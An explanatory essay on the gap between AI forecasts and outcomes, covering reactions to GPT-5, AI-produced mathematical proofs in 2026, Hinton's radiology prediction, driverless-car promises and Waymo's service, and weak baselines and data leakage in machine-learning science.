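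Much of the anger over GPT-5 had little to do with its intelligence. OpenAI had switched off its older models without warning, and users who missed the warmth of GPT-4o compared the new model to an "overworked secretary", as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days. Altman told reporters over dinner that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. He said OpenAI already had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. That claim deserved more weight than it got, though outsiders could not easily check it.

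Within five days of GPT-5's release, Futurism called the model "a bit of a dud" and relayed a suggestion that OpenAI had reached the "trough of disillusionment" on Gartner's hype cycle chart. A Los Angeles Times column carried by Magzter called GPT-5 "a bust" and judged it no better at mathematics than its predecessors, or even worse. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport asked whether AI would stay at about that summer's level for a while. He worried that improvements in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, were no longer producing leaps like those to GPT-3 and GPT-4.

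Some officials in Washington went further. David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", Fortune (2025) reported. One of his reasons was that several companies were competing closely, with no single model pulling far ahead toward AGI. Lovely quotes another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, as saying that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI, but the launch of GPT-5 alone could not do that. In *GPT-5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agreed that OpenAI had overhyped the release and that the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he pointed out that GPT-5 was several models, most or all of them the best of their kind, and he feared that the botched launch would mislead policymakers into thinking progress had stopped.

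### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 OpenAI gave the sceptics a much better example of hype. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists which are still open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

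GPT-5 had found published papers containing the solutions. On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. He called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", Hassabis called it embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post. Bubeck, who had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI and had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions in the literature.

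GPT-5's search was useful. Old mathematical papers often state a result in unfamiliar terms or bury it in a discussion of something else, so finding it takes more than typing the problem into a search engine. Weil would have been right to say that GPT-5 was excellent at finding existing research. His announcement was hype because he presented existing results as new discoveries, which would have been much better evidence of progress toward general AI.

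Soon afterwards, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. He said the solution was elegant and used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than the usual ones. The result got far less attention than the Erdős mistake.

### Talk of a correction

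By the end of 2025 journalists were writing about AI's failure to live up to its promises. MIT Technology Review ran a series called *Hype Correction*, a term it had coined for "the resetting of expectations". The blogger JL (2025) noticed a sense of relief among thoughtful technologists and investors, who had never believed the reality would match the hype. Puck discussed a possible new AI winter in 2026 and cited an MIT report that 95% of companies' AI pilot programmes fail. In *The Year AI Went Bust*, Gingerich (2026) complained that the industry had fallen short of many of its promises, but he also called AI the greatest technological innovation in a generation.

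In February 2026 Marcus wrote that "LLM mania" was subsiding. Nvidia's shares had stopped rising but had not crashed. They stood at 177 dollars, compared with 181 when GPT-5 launched six months earlier, while shares in the software company Oracle had fallen from 250 dollars to 150. Columns and share prices are better evidence of what commentators and investors think than of what the general public thinks, and 700 million people were already using ChatGPT every week when GPT-5 came out. Still, people who wrote about AI for a living clearly expected less of it than a year earlier.

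### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI's leaders did not lower their expectations. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) reported that in the spring of 2026 Greg Brockman said he was "70 to 80% there" on the way to AGI and expected to arrive within a couple of years. On May 20, seven months after the embarrassment over the literature searches, OpenAI announced a real result on an Erdős problem. One of its models had settled the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes this as the first time an LLM had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

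On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Fried reported that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics chips, in its largest training run so far. In a demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court. When asked whether this was AGI, Brockman said "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). However, Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to have reached AGI.

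Most of the experts reporters asked were impressed by the model but not convinced by OpenAI's claim. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales promised to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to declaring a new era on the basis of high scores on particular tests, and asked which humans a system has to outperform, and at what, to be "generally smarter" than them. Live Science reported that Astra scored exactly the same as the model it replaced on one independent index that combines several tests.

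Marcus (2026) had a mixed reaction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world. Testers found that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes about how each puzzle worked, which he called "extraordinarily" vindicating. But he did not accept success on the puzzles as proof of AGI. He expected many failures on open-ended, real-world tasks, and the best performance in fields where a computer can verify the answer.

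Mathematics is the clearest example of such a field, and Marcus did not have to wait long for evidence on that last point.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Five days after the Astra launch, OpenAI announced that a newer, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move and which engineers use to design aircraft. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under these equations had been an open question for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The model proved that it can, with a solution in which a smooth force sets a still fluid moving, and a vortex stretches and spirals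 inward, spinning faster as its core shrinks, until the flow stops being smooth.

OpenAI had put the model to work on all six open problems on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody else had solved two of them. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). When Navier–Stokes looked promising, the company increased the number of simultaneous AI agents from about 100 to as many as 10,000. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages over 88 hours. Checking the proof took another 17 hours in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Bubeck said the effort cost roughly 1,000 times as much as OpenAI's earlier mathematical results, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* (2026).

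Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) ranked the solution as the most important proof by an AI model up to that time, "by a significant margin". Some mathematicians were excited, while others feared that such systems would weaken human understanding and effort, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

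The proof also led to a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster said OpenAI took up the problem, and the same unusual approach, only after word of their research had spread. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before it was released, but that it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. The dispute does not affect whether the proof is correct, but it does affect how much of the idea came from the model, and therefore how strong the proof is as evidence of machine creativity.

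On October 6 OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward proving the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. That month it also published 706 significant results in a single release that mathematicians now call "The Drop".

On November 20, Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Under the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is exactly 1/2. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project toward a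 promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human yet fully understood it.

People again disagreed about what the proof meant for general AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligence, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Understanding AI took that possibility seriously but also suggested that an AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof alone can't settle the disagreement, because it came from the kind of field where Marcus had expected these systems to do best.

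Gebru and Bender (2026) had argued in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece for the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that the mathematical results of the preceding months were less novel than they looked. They had a point about some of the results. In *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that the quasi-Riemann proof used many ideas that people had already "toyed with" but had not managed to put together. Even so, he had never expected to see that result in his lifetime. He said that the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis looked, at first glance, completely different and "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

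### Mood and progress

AI solved the first famous problem in May 2026 and the most famous one in November, although commentary that January had suggested a slow year. High expectations had been no more reliable. People waiting for GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 expected a leap that did not come.

The mood after GPT-5's launch was misleading partly because people were judging a product. They compared it with Altman's promises and with the chatbot they were used to, and neither comparison showed what the laboratories could already do. Some better evidence was already public. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the launch, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Results on hard mathematical problems were a better guide to what was coming than reviews of GPT-5's personality.

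Even so, very few people foresaw how fast progress would be. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, told the Forecasting Research Institute there was a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Pessimism about chatbots doesn't explain their mistake.

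On November 13, a week before the Riemann proof, Marcus (2026) warned in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that things were "starting to fall apart". He argued mostly that training costs were rising, competition was pushing prices down, and profits were still scarce. He may well be right about the finances, but a company can lose a lot of money even if its model can prove theorems.

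## What happened in radiology and driverless cars?

Radiology and driverless cars are the two best-documented cases in which deep learning was put to use more slowly than forecast, though for different reasons. AI learned to read some kinds of scan as well as doctors do, but a program that reads X-rays well still has to fit into a hospital, and hospitals went on hiring radiologists. Driverless cars came late mostly because driving was much harder than the companies had expected. A car that drives well on an ordinary day also has to cope when the traffic lights go out.

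### Hinton's forecast and his advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. Hinton compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

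The economist Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He now separates Hinton's remark into a forecast that AI would take over the diagnosis of images and advice that medical schools should stop training people to do it. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the forecast, but the advice also depended on things he had no special knowledge of: what radiologists do all day, whether the law would let hospitals rely on software alone, and how many more scans doctors would order if scans became quicker.

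The advice was also risky because training a radiologist takes a long time. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so doctors who started one in 2016 finished around 2021 or 2022. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, they would now be missing several years' worth of new radiologists during a shortage.

### From the test set to another hospital

The forecast seemed to be coming true early. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists and can classify a scan in under a second. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, companies have since released models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases, but a tool's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals.

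The drop happens because a network learns whatever patterns in its training images correlate with the diagnosis, some of which are specific to the hospital. Suppose a hospital uses a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds. Those patients have pneumonia more often than others, so a network can improve its score by learning to recognize the portable scanner's images. This also works on test images from the same hospital, but not at a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone. The original score can therefore be misleading even without data leakage, in which information from the test cases gets into the training.

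Developers often don't check for this. Among models whose developers reported in 2024 how many sites had supplied the test data, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. Developers also tend to leave out blurry or dark images and cases on which experts disagree when they train a network, so it gets the most practice on cases that doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because both show up as bright streaks. In a 2022 study, a pneumonia detector performed worse when the disease was mild or when another lung condition resembled it.

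Doctors also behave differently when a machine helps them. The clearest evidence comes from an older generation of software for finding breast cancer on X-rays. It did well in trials, US regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2010 clinicians were using it on about 74% of American screening mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 ordinary clinics from 1998 to 2002, the seven clinics that adopted the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer than before. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while a group who read the same films without prompts caught 68%. Many of the specialists who saw prompts seem to have taken a lack of them as a sign that the film was clean. The US health insurance programme Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

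That software was much cruder than a deep network, so its failure is weak evidence about how accurate today's models are. It is better evidence about the people using them. Knowable Magazine mentions a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing wrong answers from an AI.

### Was the forecast about accuracy right?

Hinton was partly right about radiology. Knowable Magazine credits him with foresight because some AI tools now interpret images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. It also cites an analysis of 43 clinical trials in which doctors who had AI help during colonoscopies found more polyps than doctors without it. Colonoscopies aren't radiology, but the AI's task is similar. By early 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology.

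However, most radiology models detect only one finding in one type of image. A model might detect nodules on a lung scan but not a broken rib in the same image. Mousa points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of the scans that American hospitals perform. Ten years after Hinton spoke, AI does better than radiologists at some readings, but there is no good product for many others.

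Doctors can still be useful when a machine is better on average. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives the example of a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. If their mistakes were independent, the tool and the radiologist would both miss only about one nodule in 200. But someone has to decide which of the machine's answers to believe, and the mammogram studies suggest that doctors are not very good at this.

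In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that radiologists would work with AI to become more efficient. That is a fair reading of his forecast, and on that reading it looks too sweeping and its timeline too short, but it doesn't look foolish. His advice to stop training radiologists still looks wrong, because whether to train them depends on everything they do.

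### The rest of a radiologist's job

Researchers who followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent more time supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether patients needed the scans ordered for them. The study was small, and the figure would probably be much higher for radiologists who read scans from home all day. But if 36% is roughly right, a machine that read images perfectly would still leave radiologists with almost two thirds of their work.

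Faster reading also leads doctors to order more scans. If AI did all the reading and radiologists' other work grew in proportion to the number of scans, radiologists would be as busy as before after a rise in scans of about 56%. A rise that large is plausible. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, which cut the waiting time for X-ray results roughly in half, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%. One Vancouver hospital found that switching to digital images nearly doubled its radiologists' productivity on CT scans, but nobody lost a job.

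Payment and liability rules also keep doctors involved in reading scans. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers in the United States, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. A hospital that let software report alone would lose money on those patients, however accurate the software was. It could also lose its malpractice insurance. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of malpractice payouts, and some insurers now refuse to cover any diagnosis that a doctor hasn't reviewed. They worry that a faulty program could harm many more patients than a careless doctor would before anyone noticed.

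The FDA has a similar worry, so it requires more of software that works alone than of software that assists a doctor. The maker has to show that the software rejects images it can't handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few products to have met this standard. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and if glare or poor focus spoils the picture, it stops and refers the patient to a specialist. Its seller promises to pay for harm caused by the software's mistakes if the clinic followed the instructions. So far, the rules have confined automation to a few narrow jobs.

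Radiologists are doing very well. American radiology residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Average pay reached $571,000 that year, up 9%. In May 2026 a recruitment site counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since Hinton's talk, and their caseload grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. AI is probably a minor cause of this growth, since Americans have also grown older and more of them have health insurance.

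Far fewer radiologists rely on AI than the number of products suggests. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists used it, and in a 2025 survey only 19% of those who had begun trying or using it reported a high degree of success. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University called the use of AI in American radiology "surprisingly low" after years of hype. He and the physician Eric Topol blame unclear workflows, fear of lawsuits and payment systems that give hospitals little reason to use AI. They suggest that the software should handle some cases entirely and doctors the others, so that doctors don't constantly have to decide whether to trust it.

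### What the car companies promised

The bold forecast about radiology came from a scientist who had nothing to sell to hospitals, whereas most of the people making promises about driverless cars were building them.

| Date | Promise | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, who ran Google's car project, wanted the cars ready before his 11-year-old son could get a driving licence | About 2020 | The project, by then called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only around Phoenix, Arizona |
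| December 2015 | Elon Musk of Tesla expected complete autonomy in about two years | About the end of 2017 | Missed. Tesla's paid taxi rides in Austin still had human safety monitors in late 2025 |
| 2016 | Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | Ford planned to bring out cars without steering wheels | 2021 | Missed. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint project, Argo AI, in 2022 |
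| 2016 | Lyft expected most rides on its network to be autonomous | 2021 | Missed. Lyft gave up its own project in 2021 |
| 2017 | General Motors planned to launch driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Missed. Its subsidiary Cruise began driverless trips in 2021 and charged for them from 2022. General Motors closed the service in 2024 |

These examples are fairly typical. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, where he also grades his own forecasts, the roboticist Brooks (2026) keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives made up to 2017. Eighteen of them had deadlines that had passed by the end of 2025, and he finds that none of those has come true. Brooks is a strict judge, since he doesn't count a car as self-driving if people help it remotely, but Lyft's promise also fails by looser standards.

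Expectations then fell too far. A Wall Street Journal columnist wrote in 2021 that self-driving cars could be decades away, and a Bloomberg writer said in 2022 that they were going nowhere. Understanding AI's *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated* argued in 2023 that both were too pessimistic, because Waymo and Cruise already had driverless cars on the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco.

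### Rare situations

Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, took the first fully driverless ride on public roads in 2015, in a small Google car without a steering wheel or pedals. According to the timeline in Waymo's *Our mission is to be the world's most trusted driver*, it took another five years before anyone in Phoenix could order such a ride with an app. One successful trip doesn't show that a car can handle nearly everything that happens on a road, as a taxi service requires.

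If a situation comes up once in a million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 80 years. Waymo's fleet had driven 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, so it would have met that situation about 270 times. There are a great many rare situations, and a network may have seen few or no examples of each. People can usually handle a situation they have never seen because they understand what is going on.

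Early in 2023, San Francisco firefighters had to break a Cruise car's front window to stop it from driving over their hoses, and another Cruise car drove through yellow tape that police had put across a street after a storm, wrapping the tape around its sensors. In November 2025, a FedEx truck was unloading a long pallet on the steep street outside Brooks's house when a Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze past. Brooks had to walk straight at it to make it back up, and it tried twice more. A human driver would have seen that the truck was going to be there for a while and turned around.

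When the software can't work out what to do, the car slows down, stops and sends a request for help. A person then assesses the situation remotely and gives the car guidance, such as where to go next, but doesn't steer it. This works on quiet streets, where a stopped car does little harm. It is much less suitable for a freeway, which is probably one reason Waymo didn't offer driverless freeway rides to the public until November 2025 (*Waymo Is Officially Hitting the Highway*). That same month, Fast Company (2025) noted that people still monitored the cars remotely in all of Waymo's service areas. The companies don't publish how often the cars need help, but Brooks reports a common belief that it happens every few miles.

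### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut spread across San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Drivers in California are supposed to treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo had designed its cars to do the same. But the cars sometimes also sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said three days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on December 20, which caused a spike in requests and then a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer blocked intersections on already jammed streets, and Waymo suspended the service.

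Remote help is cheap only if the cars run into trouble at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. On average, about eight helpers will be busy. If a power cut stops all 1,000 cars at once, eight helpers would need about two hours to get through the queue. Human taxi drivers wouldn't have to wait for help, because each could work out what to do when the traffic lights were out.

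Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was small, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively. Brooks thinks the company had left something like a debugging feature in its software and hadn't hired enough people to support it. He also wonders what would happen if an earthquake knocked out the phone network that the helpers depend on, which is a good question that the power cut doesn't answer.

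### Waymo at the end of 2026

Despite all this, Waymo now runs a real taxi service. In September 2026 it said that Denver, San Diego and Tampa had brought it to 14 cities (Waymo, 2026). It has since added Las Vegas, and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) put the total at 15 in November. The latest weekly ride count on the company's blog is from February, when it reported more than 400,000 rides a week and 15 million in 2025 (Waymo, 2026). In March it announced 500,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as in April 2025 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*).

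Waymo's newer promises are more accurate than those of 2016, though it may still miss some of them. In 2023 it aimed to go from 10,000 trips a week to 100,000 by the summer of 2024, and it got there that August. In February 2026 co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year (Waymo, 2026). On December 2, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* still gave the latest figure as "more than 500,000".

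The cars also seem to be much safer than human drivers. Waymo calculates that over those 270 million miles, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than people would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. This is the company's own analysis, but moderate errors in the human baseline wouldn't erase such a large difference. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. Most were minor, and fewer than 1% of the county's crashes in 2026 caused a suspected serious injury.

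Nobody has shown that the service makes money. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in February, but the division of Alphabet that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division includes other businesses too, so Waymo's own loss isn't public (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo's expenses include paying people to do jobs that a taxi driver would do, such as cleaning the cars and plugging them in. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays someone about $20 to close a door that a passenger left open.

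### Which delays came from the technology?

One way to sort out the causes is to imagine that the law had given the developers everything they wanted.

Arizona came close to running that experiment for driving. The state welcomed driverless cars early, and in 2018 Waymo ordered 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. It then spent years testing in a small part of the Phoenix area, and in 2023 its commercial fleet was still in the hundreds. The delay happened because the cars weren't good enough yet, not because of regulators. The industry also tested more cautiously after one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Institutions matter more now that the cars work. For example, Waymo still can't pick people up at Los Angeles International Airport because the airport wants to finish a much-delayed train first, and some officials in San Diego want more control over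 where the cars go.

The same change in the law would have achieved less in radiology than it might seem. If Medicare had paid for scans read by software alone from 2017, hospitals would still have had single-purpose models that were less accurate outside the hospitals where they were trained. The technology's limits therefore explain a good part of why hospitals use AI so little. They don't explain why radiologists kept their jobs, because even much better models would have left radiologists with their other duties and a growing number of scans. The payment and liability rules probably matter most for the few tasks that software can already do alone, and they will matter more as the number of those tasks grows.

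The rules have some justification. Copies of the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same time, so malpractice insurers fear that one flaw in a program will harm patients everywhere at once. The power cut caused a mild version of that kind of failure.

Driving a taxi is also closer to a single task than radiology is. Once a car can drive safely, a company can afford to pay people to do what remains, even at $20 for closing a door. A hospital can't as easily hire someone cheap to discuss a tumour with a surgeon. This makes it risky to generalize from radiologists. Gans compares them to the canary in a coal mine and finds it reassuring that they still have jobs, because their work looked so easy to automate. But radiologists have legal protection and a varied job, and many other workers have neither. Machines already make 94% of the content moderation decisions at Facebook and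 98% at Instagram, according to Mousa.

### Does late success vindicate the promises?

Driverless taxis now exist, so the executives of 2016 were right that the technology was possible, which many people doubted. But most of their promises had dates, and people acted on the dates. A five-year delay matters a great deal to a company that has spent billions of dollars to be ready for 2021. Ford and Lyft both gave up before the technology worked. The dates also matter for judging the forecasts, because if a technology is possible, a forecast that it will eventually arrive can't be proved wrong.

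Driverless cars also turned out differently from what the executives promised. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" used to mean a car that a family could own and send anywhere, with no help from anyone. Waymo runs a fleet of taxis inside mapped areas, with staff on call. That service is very useful, but most Lyft rides still have human drivers, and no family owns a Ford without a steering wheel. The executives also lacked good evidence for their dates when they announced them. In 2016 Waymo's test cars still needed a human to take over for safety reasons about once every 5,000 miles, and nobody knew how long it would take to make the cars handle the situations that led to those interventions.

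By 2023 the evidence was much better, because two companies were carrying passengers without drivers. Sam Abuelsamid, an industry analyst, told Understanding AI that year that he wouldn't be surprised if Waymo and Cruise were each operating in 10 to 12 American cities by the end of 2025. Waymo had five by then and reached ten about two months later, in February 2026. He was wrong about Cruise. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, the company was not open about what had happened, and General Motors shut the service down the following year.

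## Why do results in new scientific fields often look better than they are?

Deep learning's failures are easier to miss in a scientific field than on the road, where people can see a driverless taxi blocking an intersection. In science, the main evidence that a network works is often an article by the people who built it. They choose the test problems, the older method to compare it with and the results to report. A network can then look much better than it is because the older method was slow, because clues to the test answers got into the network's data, or because nobody published the failures. All of this can happen without anyone cheating. Deep learning has held up well in protein structure prediction and weather forecasting, where the tests made these errors hard to commit.

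### Weak baselines

A baseline is the existing method that researchers compare a new one against. In physics and engineering, it is often a solver, a program that simulates air, water or plasma by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as speed and pressure change across space and time. The solver divides space into a grid of cells and time into short steps, then calculates the flow cell by cell. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. (Solving here means approximating one particular flow. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof answered a different question, whether such flows can ever break down.) A neural network trained on a solver's past results can produce an answer much more directly, and dozens of articles have claimed enormous speedups.

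McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked whether those comparisons were fair. They looked for every article that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed or computing requirements with those of a standard method. They searched publications by researchers in the field and articles citing two key papers, which gave them 358 candidates. Of these, 82 met their criteria, and 76 of those claimed to beat the standard method.

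A fair comparison had to follow two rules. It had to compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, since any solver gets faster on a coarser grid. It also had to use an efficient standard method, because the best solver for an equation can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor choice. Of the 76 articles, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, two were doubtful, and the remaining 14 tended to report smaller gains.

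McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The standard method beat the network in seven. The most cited article, which introduced a network called the Fourier neural operator, had claimed speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. In the rerun, its network was only seven times faster, even though it ran on a graphics chip and the standard method ran on a laptop's ordinary processor.

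Most of the ten reruns were of highly cited articles about simple problems, so they don't show how often networks lose across the whole field. Deciding which solver is good enough also takes judgement. The reviewers emailed the researchers behind every article, and six of the 15 replies disagreed with the reviewers. Even if the reviewers were wrong about ten of the 60 articles, about two thirds of the field's claims would still rest on weak baselines.

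### How a thousandfold speed-up shrinks

In an invented example, a solver calculates the flow around an object in 1,000 seconds with an error of 0.1%. A network takes one second, with an error of 1.6%. Its makers announce a thousandfold speed-up, although its error is 16 times as large.

The solver can also run on a coarser grid, which is faster but less accurate. If halving the number of cells in each direction makes the error four times as large, the trade-off can be calculated. In two dimensions, halving leaves a quarter of the cells and allows time steps twice as long, so the calculation takes an eighth of the time. Coarsening the grid once gives an error of 0.4% in 125 seconds. Coarsening it again gives an error of 1.6%, the same as the network's, in about 16 seconds, so the network is now 16 times faster. A better standard method that does the same calculation eight times as fast would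 need about two seconds, and the network would be only twice as fast.

Producing the training examples also takes time. Suppose the network learned from 1,000 accurate solutions, and the better method needed 125 seconds for each, or 125,000 seconds in total. Each later use of the network saves about one second, so it would have to be used roughly 125,000 times to make up for that, even if training took no time.

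In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the main application in the original article on the Fourier neural operator. The network was 440 times faster per calculation but only about 1.5 times faster once they counted all the computing time. In their own experiment on fluid seeping through a porous material, a network with an error below 1% had to solve more than 30,000 problems before it saved any computing time overall. Such large numbers are to be expected when the training examples come from running a conventional solver. If each of 1,000 examples takes at least one run, and each use of the network saves at most one, the network must be used more than 1,000 times to break even.

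Some users do have that many questions. A car designer might want rough estimates for thousands of body shapes. In *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, Huang and Stuart (2026) compared networks with well-chosen solvers on three problems, ignoring the computation needed for training. On all three, the networks could be much faster when low or moderate accuracy was enough, but the solvers did better when the user needed high accuracy. One problem was to find the air pressure on a car's surface, which the network could predict directly, whereas the solver had to calculate the flow of air all around the car. So learned solvers are useful, though more narrowly than the early articles suggested.

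Weak baselines have remained a problem since the review. In *Generative AI in Turbulence*, Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026) think the literature probably still overstates the success of machine learning. They partly blame researchers from outside the field, who may not know which standard method is most efficient. They also complain that AI researchers like to test their methods on a smooth two-dimensional flow that lacks the violent small-scale fluctuations of real turbulence. Success on such an easy problem would be misleading even with a perfect baseline.

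### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when a model gets a clue to the test answers that it would not have in real use. The clue raises the model's test score without making it more accurate in practice. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data.

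The simplest kind of leakage is testing a model on the cases it learned from, but leakage can also be less obvious. One study of gene mutations was supposed to show that its model worked on new patients, but it used tissue images from the same patients for both training and testing. Biferale and Buzzicotti point out a similar problem with snapshots of a turbulent flow. Two snapshots taken a moment apart are nearly identical, so a researcher who splits the snapshots at random will test the network on near-copies of its training data.

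Sometimes one of a model's inputs is a clue to the answer. For example, the inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether each patient was taking drugs for it.

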